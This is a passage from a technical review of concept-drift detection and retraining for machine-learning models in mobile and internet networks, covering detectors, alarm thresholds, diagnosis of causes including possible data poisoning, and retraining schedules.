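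For forecasts, the counterpart of confidence is an uncertainty range. *TUBO* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the traffic between pairs of nodes on three internet backbones. It runs each neural network many times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty is the standard deviation σ of the resulting forecasts, which is small when the forecasts are similar.

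They then adjusted σ to match the errors more closely. Across four model types and three networks, this raised its correlation with the absolute error from between 0.29 and 0.43 to between 0.50 and 0.62. The adjusted σ accounts for about 25% to 38% of the variation in absolute error (the correlation squared), so it is informative but far from a substitute for the true error.

For each forecast, TUBO picks the model with the smallest σ. Yuan and colleagues add that higher uncertainty on unfamiliar patterns also alerts users to a possible shift in the data, but they don't test how often such an alert would be right. They treat adapting to drift as a separate problem. Their main result, a fourfold reduction in error, is little evidence that σ works as a warning, since part of the reduction comes from removing traffic bursts before training. σ can also stay small when a model repeats the same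 outdated relation in every run.

TUBO does issue one explicit warning, a burst forecast from a separate model. When that model predicts a burst, the application uses live measurements instead of the traffic forecast. Yuan and colleagues report up to 94% accuracy for these warnings. But bursts make up only 0.8% to 2.2% of the data, so if the 94% covers every time step, a model that never predicted a burst would score higher.

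### Internal representations on two wireless tasks

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (2024) describes DriftLens, a detector that measures distances between the distributions of a neural network's representations. It is meant for data such as text or images, where a histogram of the raw inputs is of little use. According to the paper, many label-free detectors are inaccurate or need too much computation to run in real time.

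Tziouvaras and colleagues applied a similar idea to radio measurements. Their detector, ALERT, trains a small neural network on the original labelled data. It then passes the old data and the new data, which need no labels, through this network and keeps only the representations from the upper layers. It applies the KS test and the PSI to both the raw data and the representations, and combines the four results into one score for deciding whether to retrain.

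The two tasks were to recognise faults in wireless links and to locate a Bluetooth transmitter in a campus park from the signal strength at 25 receivers. Leaves weaken the Bluetooth signal. At one receiver, readings for the same transmitter position ranged from −102 to −78 dBm (a logarithmic unit of signal power) in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring.

| Detector | Transmitter task: drifted batches found | Transmitter task: false alarms | F1 | Link task: F1 |
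|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cramér–von Mises test | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| PSI on raw data | 2 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

ALERT beat all ten standard tests, including the two in the table. It took 17.2 seconds on the transmitter data, while the standard tests took less than 0.1 seconds, but the difference hardly matters for drift that develops over weeks. The paper's conclusion describes 0.90 and 0.88 as the accuracy that AI models keep when ALERT triggers retraining, but its tables list them as scores for detecting drifted batches.

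The PSI's result on the transmitter task is suspicious. Reversing each of its decisions would have caught eight of the ten drifted batches with two false alarms, nearly as good as ALERT. This looks more like a badly set limit or a fault in the calculation than a weakness of the index. On the link task, five of the eight batches were drifted, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had a precision of 5/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77, a higher F1 than either standard test in the table.

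The same group tested two further detectors on these datasets in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*. One, CFPT, uses the deployed model's confidence. It keeps only the predictions on new data with at least 90% confidence and treats them as if they were true labels. A second model trains for five rounds on the original data, and a copy continues for five rounds on the new data with these substitute labels. CFPT compares their F1 scores round by round:

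U = (1/5) Σ |Fᵢ(original) − Fᵢ(new)|

CFPT raises an alarm if U exceeds 0.5. With too many rounds, the copy learns the new data and the difference shrinks. The other detector, TabAutoDrift, learns a representation from the unlabelled new data and checks how well a classifier built on that representation handles the original labelled data. It does not use the deployed model.

On the transmitter task, TabAutoDrift found nine of ten drifted batches and CFPT found eight, and neither raised a false alarm. Their F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.88. DDM scored highest among the older methods, at 0.70. However, DDM normally needs true values, and here it received the deployed model's lack of confidence in place of the model's errors, so its score does not show how well it would work with real errors. On the link task, CFPT classified all eight batches correctly. TabAutoDrift had an F1 score of 0.80, the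 same as Page-Hinkley and barely above the 0.77 that a detector would get by flagging every batch.

Neither detector can identify a change in P(y | x) alone, because x is the only part of the new data they use. CFPT's substitute labels don't help, because the old model produces them using the old relation between x and y. The researchers nevertheless describe both detectors as independent of the type of drift and able to flag any change large enough to justify retraining. In their experiments, the drift came from transmitter positions and link faults that were missing from the training data, which changed P(x) too. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests on other types of drift.

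### Signals from traffic forecasting models

*Dual Self-Attention is What You Need for Model Drift Detection* (Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, 2025) describes a drift detector built on a single autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct a forecasting model's inputs and predictions. A large reconstruction error suggests that the inputs or predictions have changed. The autoencoder also computes attention scores, which describe how strongly it connects different inputs and time steps. If the pattern of these scores differs too much from the one stored after training, the system reports concept drift.

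They tested it on mobile traffic from Milan, 5G traces from an Irish operator and resource use in a laboratory core network. Its F1 reached 93.5%, while the other methods scored around 77% on the two time series. Longer windows made detection more accurate but slower. The paper reports a 94.7% reduction in detection delay, but that is measured against the average of three other methods, one of which took hours or days. Another of the three, ADWIN, had the shortest delays of all the methods tested.

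The evidence for detecting concept drift is weaker. Ameur and colleagues trained a throughput model on a stationary phone streaming Netflix, taking a reading every two seconds. They then switched to a phone downloading files in a moving car, taking a reading every 30 seconds. They argue that ordinary tests would miss this change because the inputs and predictions keep similar distributions. But the inputs they list include speed and location, so a simple test on speed should have detected that the phone was moving. Attention scores are also computed from the model's inputs and outputs, so they can't reveal a change in P(y | x) alone.

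Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, look instead at which past time steps a forecasting model relies on. Their method gives each time step a relevance score, converts the traffic series into a two-dimensional pattern and correlates the two. This produces a vector v of correlations for each forecast. The drift signal compares the newest correlation with the average of the others, and divides by the average of the previous vector:

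Δᵢ = (vᵢ[0] − mean of the other vᵢ) / mean of vᵢ₋₁

An alarm goes off when Δ exceeds a threshold, set at 10 in the example. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the numerator of Δ can't exceed 2, and Δ can pass 10 only if the previous average was below 0.2. If that average is 0.01, a difference of just over 0.1 triggers the alarm. The alarm may therefore reflect a denominator near zero as much as a real change in the network.

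The paper won a Best Paper Award at GLOBECOM, a large communications conference. In the abstract, Fentazi and colleagues claim accurate and timely detection on "real-world 5G network data", but the data are the Milan records, which were published in 2015, before commercial 5G. They added artificial gradual drift to these records. They show charts in which Δ responds, but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with another method. They acknowledge that distinguishing minor fluctuations from genuine drift remains a significant challenge.

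### Real measurements with constructed drift

Nearly all these studies used real measurements, but the researchers arranged the drift. Yang and Rossi left some applications out of the training data. Tziouvaras and colleagues placed drifted data in every third batch of the transmitter task, and the link faults were already artificial. In the later study by the same group, 10% to 55% of each drifted batch came from unseen positions or faults. Ameur and colleagues simulated abnormal traffic and switched applications. The change from winter to spring was natural, but nobody tested the locating model throughout the weeks when the leaves grew.

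Constructed drift can show whether a detector responds at all, because the researchers know which batches should trigger it. But drifted batches are probably far more common in these tests than in service. If an operator checked a model every week and harmful drift began in two weeks of the year, ALERT's rates on the transmitter task would produce an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false ones. Only about 42% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 90% in the published test.

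Even the false-alarm rates are uncertain. With no false alarms in 20 unchanged batches, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With none in three batches, as for CFPT on the link task, it could be as high as 63%. The group repeated its experiments 200 times, but on the same batches. The repetitions therefore show how much the training varies but add no new cases of drift.

The settings may not carry over either. Ameur and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which requires a record of when drift occurred, and an operator with a new model has no such record. CFPT and TabAutoDrift have an advantage because the researchers fixed their settings beforehand and used them for both tasks.

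A more convincing test would use a long record in which the network changed naturally, such as the year of Czech traffic described earlier. Engineers could run a detector on it week by week without the true values, then use those values to check whether the alarms came before accuracy fell.

### Which signal to use, and how to check it

Since no signal covers every kind of change, the choice depends on the model's job and on what else the operator records:

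| Model | What to watch before true values arrive | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 180 days ahead | Inputs by group of cells, upgrade records, changes to KPI definitions | Users who change their habits while the inputs stay the same |
| Forecast minutes ahead | The error itself, with uncertainty as an extra warning for single forecasts | Little, if the measurements keep arriving |
| Traffic classifier | Gradient or representation scores, share of traffic assigned to each service | A service whose traffic comes to look like another's |
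| Fault detector | Inputs, distribution of anomaly scores, response to replayed faults | New faults that look like normal operation |
| Video-quality estimator | Packet patterns, estimated quality, known changes to video apps | A new app version that gives different quality with similar packets |
| Radio controller | Share of unfamiliar network states, distribution of chosen settings | A familiar setting that now has a different effect |

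Label-free tests add little for forecasts only minutes ahead, because the true values arrive soon enough for a monitor like that of Fu and colleagues to use the losses directly. Traffic classifiers probably benefit most from these tests, because their true values are hard to obtain and new applications tend to change the inputs.

The operator should store the signal with each prediction and compare it with the prediction's error once the true value arrives. When the delay is long, operators can easily pair the wrong dates. They should compare a day's PSI value with the errors of the forecasts made that day, not with the errors that become known that day.

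Suppose after a year the errors turn out to have been high in eight of 52 weeks. The signal raised an alarm in ten weeks, including six of those eight, so its precision was 60% and its recall 75%. Ten alarms in randomly chosen weeks would have caught only about 1.5 of the eight, so the signal was useful. If it had caught only one or two, the operator could drop it and spare staff from investigating its alarms. With enough past data, engineers can run this check before deployment by adding the signal to the backtest.

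If true values don't become available on their own, the operator has to collect some, and it should do so in weeks without an alarm as well as in weeks with one. Otherwise it can't find the accuracy losses that the detector missed or calculate the detector's recall. The same applies to individual connections. If staff label only those classified with low confidence, they will never find the ones that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so part of the sample has to be random.

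If the two weeks that the signal missed in the example both followed capacity upgrades and the inputs had not changed, a lower alarm limit would not have helped. In that case, the operator should schedule a check against true values after every upgrade.

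## Setting alarm limits and finding the cause

Every check for drift needs a limit at which it raises an alarm, and a limit that works for one series can be useless for a whole network. LEAF's data contain 224 KPIs for each of up to 898 base stations. An operator that tests every KPI at every station once a day runs:

224 × 898 = 201,152 tests a day

If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about 2,012 alarms on a day when nothing has changed. At ten minutes each, these would keep 42 people busy for an eight-hour day.

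### Reducing the number of false alarms

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. If engineers sort the stations into 30 groups of about 30 similar ones, they need 224 × 30 = 6,720 tests and can expect 67 false alarms a day. Many KPIs rise and fall together, so ten well-chosen ones might be enough, which would leave 300 tests and three false alarms a day. But grouping makes a fault at one station harder to detect, because the other 29 healthy stations dilute it. Where true values arrive quickly, the operator can instead test only the model's error at each station, which takes 898 tests and produces about nine false alarms a day.

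Raising an alarm only after a series exceeds its limit two days in a row also reduces false alarms. If the days are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, or about 20 a day across all 201,152 series. Requiring three days leaves one false alarm every five days. But network KPIs tend to stay high or low for several days. If a series above its limit today has a 50% chance of being above it tomorrow, the two-day rule still produces about 1,006 false alarms a day.

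A metric that hovers around its limit can raise and clear the same alarm many times. Hysteresis reduces this by using one level to raise the alarm and another to clear it. If the alarm starts at 0.12 and clears at 0.10, an error that wanders between 0.11 and 0.13 raises one alarm instead of a new one every few days. 3GPP, which develops mobile network standards, includes a hysteresis setting in its data model for monitoring performance metrics.

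Engineers can also correct the limit for the number of tests. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by that number. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a day, each test's false-alarm rate must be 0.05 / 201,152, or about 0.000025%. For normally distributed readings, this raises the limit from 2.3 to 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. A rise of four standard deviations would have a 95% chance of triggering the original test, but only a 15% chance of triggering the corrected one.

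*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns of this loss and recommends limiting the false discovery rate, roughly the share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from the p-value of each test, the probability of a reading at least this unusual if nothing has changed. Engineers sort all N p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which:

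pₖ ≤ (k / N) × q

Here q is the share of false alarms operators will accept. They then raise alarms for the k smallest p-values. If q is 10% and k is 500, the limit is 500 / 201,152 × 10%, or about 0.025%. Unchanged series would produce about 50 p-values below that limit by chance, a tenth of the 500 alarms. Because the limit rises with k, it is more lenient when many series change at once, such as after a network-wide upgrade.

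This calculation assumes the tests are independent, but the KPIs of one station aren't. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) cites Benjamini and Yekutieli's later version for dependent tests. That version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, about 12.8 for this network, so it misses more real changes.

None of these corrections considers what an alarm is worth. An operator should investigate one if:

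probability that it is genuine × cost of ignoring a genuine one > cost of investigating

Suppose an investigation costs €100. At a busy station where ignoring real drift would cost €5,000, an alarm is worth investigating if it has at least a 2% chance of being genuine. At a quiet station where ignoring drift would cost €200, the chance has to be at least 50%. Planners can also set separate limits for forecasts that are too high and too low, since the two errors have different costs.

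### False alarms against delay

In this invented example, the daily error at each of 898 stations is normally distributed with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Drift then raises the mean at one station to 0.12.

| Limit for one day's error | False alarms a day, whole network | Average wait for an alarm at the drifted station |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 20.4 | 2 days |
| 0.13 | 5.6 | 3.2 days |
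| 0.14 | 1.2 | 6.3 days |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 15 days |

Raising the alarm limit from 0.12 to 0.15 removes 99% of false alarms, but a 50% rise in error then takes about two weeks to detect.

Weekly averages are a better compromise. With a limit of 0.11 on each station's weekly mean, the operator gets a false alarm somewhere in the network about once in 31 weeks. The drifted station has a 91% chance of triggering an alarm at the end of its first full week. These figures again assume that days are independent. A weekly rule would not detect a sudden, severe failure until the end of the week, so an operator can run both rules, with a high limit for single days and a lower one for weekly means.

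Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution, so engineers should set the final limits by replaying past data. They run the detector over at least a year of records as if it were live, once for each limit they are considering. Each time, they count the alarms in periods with no known events, and the days from each known event to the first alarm after it. They can then choose the lowest limit that produces no more alarms than staff can handle, and confirm it on data from a later period.

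It is hard to know when drift really occurred. Liu and colleagues had no record of this for the LEAF data, so they compared the alarms with obvious disturbances such as missing data and the pandemic. When run on the errors for download volume, KSWIN raised alarms around June 2019, December 2019 and April 2021, and at the beginning and end of the COVID-19 quarantine. The detector evidently reacts to large disturbances, but this comparison can't show how many smaller drifts it missed.

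A drift detector chosen using someone else's data may not work on an operator's own. Poenaru-Olaru (2026), in *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift*, studied models that predict failures, find anomalies and forecast capacity in IT operations. Whether a detector was a good guide to maintenance depended on the dataset, and a poorly chosen detector could lead to too few updates or unnecessary retraining.

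### The order of diagnosis

An alarm gives engineers a date and perhaps a location, but they still have to find the cause. It makes sense to start with causes that are common and quick to check.

| What to check, in order | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Data feed and KPI definitions | Missing records, or a constant ratio between old and new values |
| Upgrades and configuration changes | Error rises at each station on its own change date, but not at similar unchanged stations |
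| Season and events | The same pattern a year earlier, or a match with the time and place of a storm or festival |
| Lasting change in demand | The change persists, and separate records confirm it |
| Manipulation | Stored data differ from the original, or someone altered them without authorisation |

Experience at Google supports checking the data feed first. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages of one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in slides on the same subject, lists badly validated software releases, overload and faulty interactions between systems as the usual causes. Outages are easier to notice than a gradual loss of accuracy, so the proportions may differ for drift, but checking the feed takes little work. If every station's data volume suddenly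 drops to a thousandth of what it was, someone has changed the unit. If a KPI has been revised, engineers can compute it from the raw counters under both definitions and see whether the alarm disappears under the old one.

The log of network changes is harder to interpret because it contains so many entries. *CIPAT* (Patel, Ge and colleagues, 2024), a study with AT&T, describes thousands of configuration changes a week in mid-sized North American cities. Suppose a city has 10,000 cells and 3,000 changes a week, spread at random. About 26% of cells will have at least one change in any given week. Chance alone would therefore lead about 26 of 100 alarms to follow a change within a week, but a count of 70 would be worth investigating.

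Patel and colleagues compare intermediate network metrics, such as the number of handovers, before and after a change. They use each metric's median over the seven days on either side and treat differences within 3% as normal variation. This removes some noise, but a storm or a holiday in the second week can still look like an effect of the change. In workshop slides, Zhang (2026) lists demand, user movement and weather among the factors that hide a configuration's true effect, and describes manual checks by radio engineers as still the dominant practice.

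Comparing changed cells with similar unchanged ones removes much of this problem. If the forecast error rises from 0.08 to 0.12 in the changed cells and from 0.08 to 0.11 in the others, only 0.01 of the rise can be attributed to the change. *Litmus*, a method that Mahimkar and colleagues at AT&T tested on live cellular networks, uses the dependence between locations to assess changes. The comparison cells must be of the same type as the changed ones, because a setting can have different effects on different types. Patel and colleagues give the example of antenna tilt, which may increase the number of connections at a rural site and make no difference at an urban one.

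Operators often try a new configuration on part of the network for five to seven days, then extend or reverse it. These trials can help diagnose drift. If the error rises when the trial starts and falls again when engineers reverse the change, the configuration is a much more likely cause than the weather. Updates to customers' phones don't appear in the operator's log, but splitting the error by phone model may reveal them.

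Seasonal causes are plausible and easy to accept without proof. Ericsson's *What causes increased dropped calls during summer* explains how leaves can absorb or block part of a radio signal. Neighbouring cells then overlap less, so calls are more likely to drop when users move between them. But the article adds that researchers and engineers have rarely been able to test such explanations formally. An operator could compare wooded sites with treeless ones over several summers. If dropped calls rise equally at both, leaves are probably not the main cause.

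If the earlier checks find nothing, that isn't enough to show a lasting change in demand, because they would also miss an upgrade that nobody logged. Operators can find out by comparing separate records. If the base stations report 30% more traffic but the core gateways carry no more than before, the base station counters are probably wrong. If both show the increase and the area also has more subscribers, demand has very likely changed.

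### Telling drift from an attack

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. A drift detector measures differences in data or errors, so it can't show whether the corruption was deliberate. A faulty script that mislabels a thousand connections produces the same statistics as an attacker who mislabels them in the same way.

The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether a network model is drifting or under attack. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies say that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. But the 2020 lockdown, the new cell on the 5G testbed and the flow exporter update on the Czech network all caused abrupt changes, and none was an attack. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a change of units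 from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt too. An attacker who knows the rule also has a reason to proceed slowly.

Suppose an operator sees 100 harmful changes a year, one of which is an attack, and that 90% of attacks and 30% of other changes are abrupt. The operator should then expect 0.9 abrupt attacks and 29.7 other abrupt changes a year, so only about 3% of abrupt changes are attacks. An abrupt change is therefore worth a closer look, but it is probably not an attack.

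Drift alarms don't reliably locate poisoned data. In tests on data from networks of connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found that alarms from a detector related to DDM rarely coincided with the altered samples. Even when they did, according to the paper, this does not confirm that the alteration caused the change in the model's performance.

The history of the data provides better evidence. If the operator stored a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes whenever the data change) with each batch, it can check whether anyone altered the batch afterwards. The hash does not help if the data were already false when they arrived, so engineers can also compare the data with measurements from separate equipment and check whether the suspicious records come from a few sources.

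Operators can also run the previous version of the model on current data. If it is still accurate and the retrained version is not, the fault lies in the new training data or the training process, and network conditions are unlikely to be the cause. Bad data may have got in by accident, so the operator still has to find out how it happened. Staff should check for manipulation last because it is probably the rarest cause, but they should report direct signs of tampering to the security team immediately and keep the suspect data unchanged.

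### Locating the error with LEAF

All these checks are quicker if engineers know where the error is concentrated. Liu and colleagues built two charts for this purpose, the LEAplot and the LEAgram. They work with any forecasting model, because they need only its training data, the new data and its forecasts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the model's inputs by importance. Engineers shuffle the values of one input at random and measure how much worse the forecasts become. The more they suffer, the more the model relies on that input.
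2. Group inputs that are correlated with each other, and leave out those with no importance.
3. Choose the most important input in each group to represent it.
4. Split that input's range into bins with about equal numbers of samples, and compute the NRMSE in each. A chart of these errors is the LEAplot.
5. Arrange the errors by date as well, and keep their sign. This is the LEAgram, which uses enough bins to show every sample separately.

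Grouping keeps the results readable, since 224 KPIs would otherwise need 224 charts. It also means choosing among near-duplicate KPIs. If two inputs carry the same information, shuffling one may barely affect the forecasts because the model can use the other, so the shuffled input's importance score can be misleadingly low.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the charts on a CatBoost model for download volume, after their detector raised an alarm in early 2022. The most important group contained 32 inputs, represented by past download volume. The next group concerned bad coverage, followed by one concerning gaps in voice calls. The researchers reviewed these groups with the operator's staff to check that they made sense.

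The LEAplot for past download volume showed that early-2022 errors were more than ten times those in the training data when the volume was between 600,000 and 1.3 million (the paper gives the unit as Mb in one place and Mbps in another). This comparison exaggerates the deterioration, because the model was fitted to the training samples and its errors on them are normally low. A fairer comparison is with the dataset as a whole, and the early-2022 errors in that range were still nearly six times as large.

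Errors were high above 1.5 million because the training data contained no volumes that large, so the model had to extrapolate. The bad-coverage chart had a similar gap above 200,000. Between 600,000 and 1.3 million, however, the training data did include comparable volumes, and the model had once forecast them well. The errors in that range may have arisen because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, or because another input moved outside its old range. Samples with high errors in one chart did not always have high errors in the other, so the two charts show partly different problems.

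The researchers then traced the errors to individual base stations. They found that the worst 5% were mostly suburban and linked this to the winter break. The LEAgram showed whether the forecasts were too high or too low. From October 2021, the model forecast too much traffic at many stations with volumes above 600,000. Above one million, it also made some forecasts that were too low.

The winter break is a plausible explanation, but the charts don't prove it. People return from a winter break every year, and the static model's error for download volume had been rising since March 2021. The study did not compare the suburban stations with similar stations where users' movements had not changed.

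An invented example shows how such a chart can mislead. An operator has 100 busy stations and 100 quiet ones, and installs new radios at 40 of the busy stations and five of the quiet ones. The forecast error is 0.20 at stations with new radios and 0.08 at the rest. The average error is therefore 0.128 for the busy stations and 0.086 for the quiet ones, so a LEAplot of data volume shows a problem at high volume. Engineers can see that volume makes no difference only after they split each group by type of radio.

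Fentazi and colleagues also want their drift detector, AIEurolens, to distinguish errors caused by unpredictable data from those caused by faults in the model, such as poor training or an unsuitable design. An operator can test any suggested cause by removing it at a few randomly chosen stations, for example by restoring an old setting, and checking whether the error falls there and stays high at the others.

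## Retraining, correcting or replacing a degraded model

Once engineers know why a model has lost accuracy, they have seven options. Retraining is the usual choice, but it takes time, can make the model worse, and doesn't fix a broken data feed.

| Option | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | The loss is small or will pass | The loss grows |
| Correct the output | Forecasts run steadily high or low, and true values arrive quickly | The correction outlasts the drift |
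| Retrain on a schedule | Changes are frequent and retraining is cheap | The model learns from an unusual fortnight |
| Retrain on an alarm | Long stable periods separate the changes | The detector misses a change |
| Prepare before a planned change | The change has a date and a known design | The real network differs from the simulated one |
| Roll back to the previous version | The new version is at fault | The previous version is out of date too |
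| Fall back to a simple rule | No version is reliable, or the cause is unknown | The rule is less accurate than a healthy model |

A rollback to an earlier version takes minutes and fixes faults that came with the new version, such as bad training data, but it can't correct for a change in the network. After the capacity upgrade in the congestion example, every earlier version of the model would also have been based on the assumption that half of the heavy-load hours are congested.

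A simple rule may be safer than a degraded model. A demand forecast can fall back to the value from the same hour a week earlier, and a radio controller to a fixed standard setting. Suppose the rule has an error of 0.14 and the model's error has risen from its normal 0.10 to 0.18. Switching to the rule immediately reduces the error and gives engineers time to find the cause. If the model's error had risen only to 0.12, switching would make the forecasts worse. The operator has to keep measuring the rule's error while the model is in use to know which is more accurate.

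### How often to retrain

The best interval depends on the cost of retraining and on how fast the damage grows. Suppose each retraining costs c, including the checks, and the daily loss from an ageing model starts at zero and grows by r every day. With a retraining every τ days, the average daily cost is:

cost(τ) = c / τ + r × τ / 2

If each retraining costs c and the daily loss from drift grows by r each day, the average daily cost is lowest when the model is retrained every τ = √(2c / r) days. For example, if a retraining costs €500 and the daily loss grows by €10 a day, the best interval is 10 days, at an average cost of €100 a day. Monthly retraining would cost about €167 a day. The formula assumes that retraining always restores full accuracy, which it did not do in the LEAF study.

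Liu and colleagues retrained CatBoost models at five different intervals over more than three years, each time on the latest 14 days of data. The table shows the change in average NRMSE compared with a static model, so negative figures are improvements.

| Interval | Retrainings | Download volume | Peak users | Throughput | Connection success | Call drop rate | Voice gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
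| 7 days | 169 | −40.34% | −55.36% | −27.21% | −48.00% | +47.79% | −0.38% |
| 30 days | 39 | −30.66% | −43.73% | −21.40% | −40.12% | −0.75% | +2.75% |
| 90 days | 13 | −16.83% | −16.12% | −19.07% | −27.33% | +7.89% | +42.24% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12.22% | −0.34% | −14.85% | −18.82% | −4.20% | +76.28% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2.27% | −5.13% | −10.65% | −11.53% | −5.97% | +6.07% |

For download volume, monthly retraining cut the error by 30.66% and weekly retraining by 40.34%. The weekly schedule required 130 more retrainings for an additional reduction of 9.68 percentage points, or 0.07 points each, compared with 0.79 points each for the 39 monthly retrainings. If the static model's NRMSE is 0.116, as it was for one CatBoost model in the study, monthly retraining would lower it to 0.080 and weekly retraining to 0.069. Planners may not need the improvement from 0.080 to 0.069.

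For the call drop rate, weekly retraining raised the error by 47.79%, and yearly retraining worked better. The result for voice gaps with retraining every 180 days may come from one or two unusual two-week training windows, because each model stays in service for half a year.

The benefit of weekly retraining may also be overstated. The researchers scored each model on the days until the next retraining, but the paper is unclear about whether the forecasts were made on those days or were for those days. If they were for those days, the retrained model could not have produced them in service, because they would have been made half a year earlier, before it existed.

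### Why newer data can make a model worse

A model learns whatever happened during its training period, including things that will not happen again. The simplest forecast shows the problem. Suppose an operator predicts next week's traffic as the average of the last n weeks. Traffic grows by b a week and also varies at random with a standard deviation of σ. Then:

mean squared error = σ² + σ²/n + b² × (n + 1)² / 4

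No forecast can avoid the first term. The second arises because a model trained on a short window fits random variation as if it were a pattern, and the third comes from using old data while traffic grows. With σ = 10 GB and b = 1 GB, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 14.2 GB for a one-week window, 11.4 GB for six weeks and 16.9 GB for 26 weeks. Without growth, the third term is zero and the 26-week window has the lowest error of the three, 10.2 GB.

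The LEAF table roughly fits this. The standard deviation of download volume is 0.81 times its mean, and each increase in retraining frequency helped. The standard deviation of the call drop rate is 2.48 times its mean, and two weeks of data probably contain too few or too many of the bursts that matter.

Liu and colleagues add that conditions after a sudden change may resemble older data more than recent data. They trained volume models on five fortnights between 2018 and 2020, and the models trained on more recent data did not always forecast better. Retraining on a fixed schedule can also happen just before a change instead of after it, and replacing all the data throws away old examples that are still useful.

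### Choosing which data to keep

LEAF retrains a model only after an alarm and chooses the training data based on where the model's errors are. It starts with a LEAplot, which gives the error on the newest samples for each bin of the model's most important input. It then removes part of the old training set and replaces it with samples from all the data collected so far, including the newest, taking more from bins with high errors. At the next alarm, LEAF starts from this rebuilt set.

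LEAF favours high-error bins more strongly for the more variable KPIs. A bin's weight is proportional to its error for the three steadier KPIs, and to the cube of its error for the three whose standard deviation exceeds their mean. If three bins have an error of 0.05 and a fourth has 0.15, the fourth supplies half of the new samples with proportional weights and 90% with cubic weights.

The next table compares LEAF with plain retraining on the latest data after each alarm, for CatBoost models on the growing network of up to 898 base stations. The number of retrainings is in brackets.

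| KPI | Plain retraining on alarm | LEAF, one group of inputs | LEAF, best number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −30.76% (24) | −32.09% (37) | −32.80% (30) |
| Peak users | −50.89% (24) | −45.75% (24) | −51.72% (26) |
| Throughput | −22.19% (30) | −22.58% (27) | −22.58% (27) |
| Connection success | −44.01% (25) | −43.66% (26) | −48.01% (33) |
| Call drop rate | −6.79% (7) | −1.33% (9) | −7.15% (8) |
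| Voice gaps | −13.21% (15) | −2.06% (13) | −11.99% (17) |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that LEAF consistently outperforms both periodic and triggered retraining. With one group of inputs, LEAF does worse than plain retraining on four of the six KPIs. With the best number of groups it does better on five, but the researchers picked that number for each KPI after seeing the results, and an operator would have to pick it in advance. The comparison also leaves out weekly retraining, which cut the errors for volume, peak users and throughput by 4 to 8 points more than LEAF's best version, although it needed 169 retrainings.

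LEAF looks better as protection against a bad retraining. On the 412 stations present throughout, plain retraining triggered by an alarm raised the error for voice gaps by 44.56%, while LEAF lowered it by 6.24%. LEAF did not always help with other types of model. Across four model types and six KPIs on those stations, it raised the error in three of the 24 combinations, although the paper's text says it never did.

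Daily retraining brought almost no benefit at Puffer, where each day's model learnt from a million samples drawn at random from the previous two weeks. Most video sessions are alike, so a random sample contains many near-duplicates and few of the rare sessions in which video stalls. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024), in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, attribute the poor results to this imbalance and propose Memento, a program that selects training data by keeping rare samples and discarding common ones.

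Memento puts similar samples into batches of 256 and measures how far each batch is from the others. A batch with many close neighbours has a high density ρ. When the memory exceeds a million samples, Memento discards batches at random, with these probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ρᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ / T)

At the default T of 0.01, a batch whose density is 0.02 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be discarded. By default, Memento retrains the model only when the estimated coverage of the stored samples has grown by 10% since the last training.

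In a 292-day live trial on Puffer, which assigns sessions at random, video stalled for 0.20% of viewing time with Memento's model and 0.24% with a model that had not been retrained since February 2019. This amounts to about 7.2 seconds an hour instead of 8.6, and Dietmüller and colleagues report a 14% reduction. Picture quality was about 0.14% lower with Memento. Memento retrained four times in the first eight days and only three times after that.

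The reported improvement is also 3.5 times that from daily random retraining. This comparison is weaker, because the daily-retrained version left the trial after 17 days and its figure comes mostly from earlier years. But seven retrainings replaced almost 300, which is a large reduction in effort.

Keeping every rare sample would be a mistake, because measurement errors and freak events are rare too. Dietmüller and colleagues also ran a version with T = 0, which always discards the densest batch. It retrained 14 times, reduced stalls by about as much, and lowered picture quality by 4.4%. In an earlier trial, a similar version had filled its memory with so many rare samples that it no longer did well on ordinary sessions.

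### Retraining on an alarm

In LEAF's tests on a growing network, simply retraining the model when a drift alarm fired produced lower errors than retraining it monthly for all six KPIs, and required between 7 and 30 retrainings instead of 39. Other studies found a smaller difference or the opposite result.

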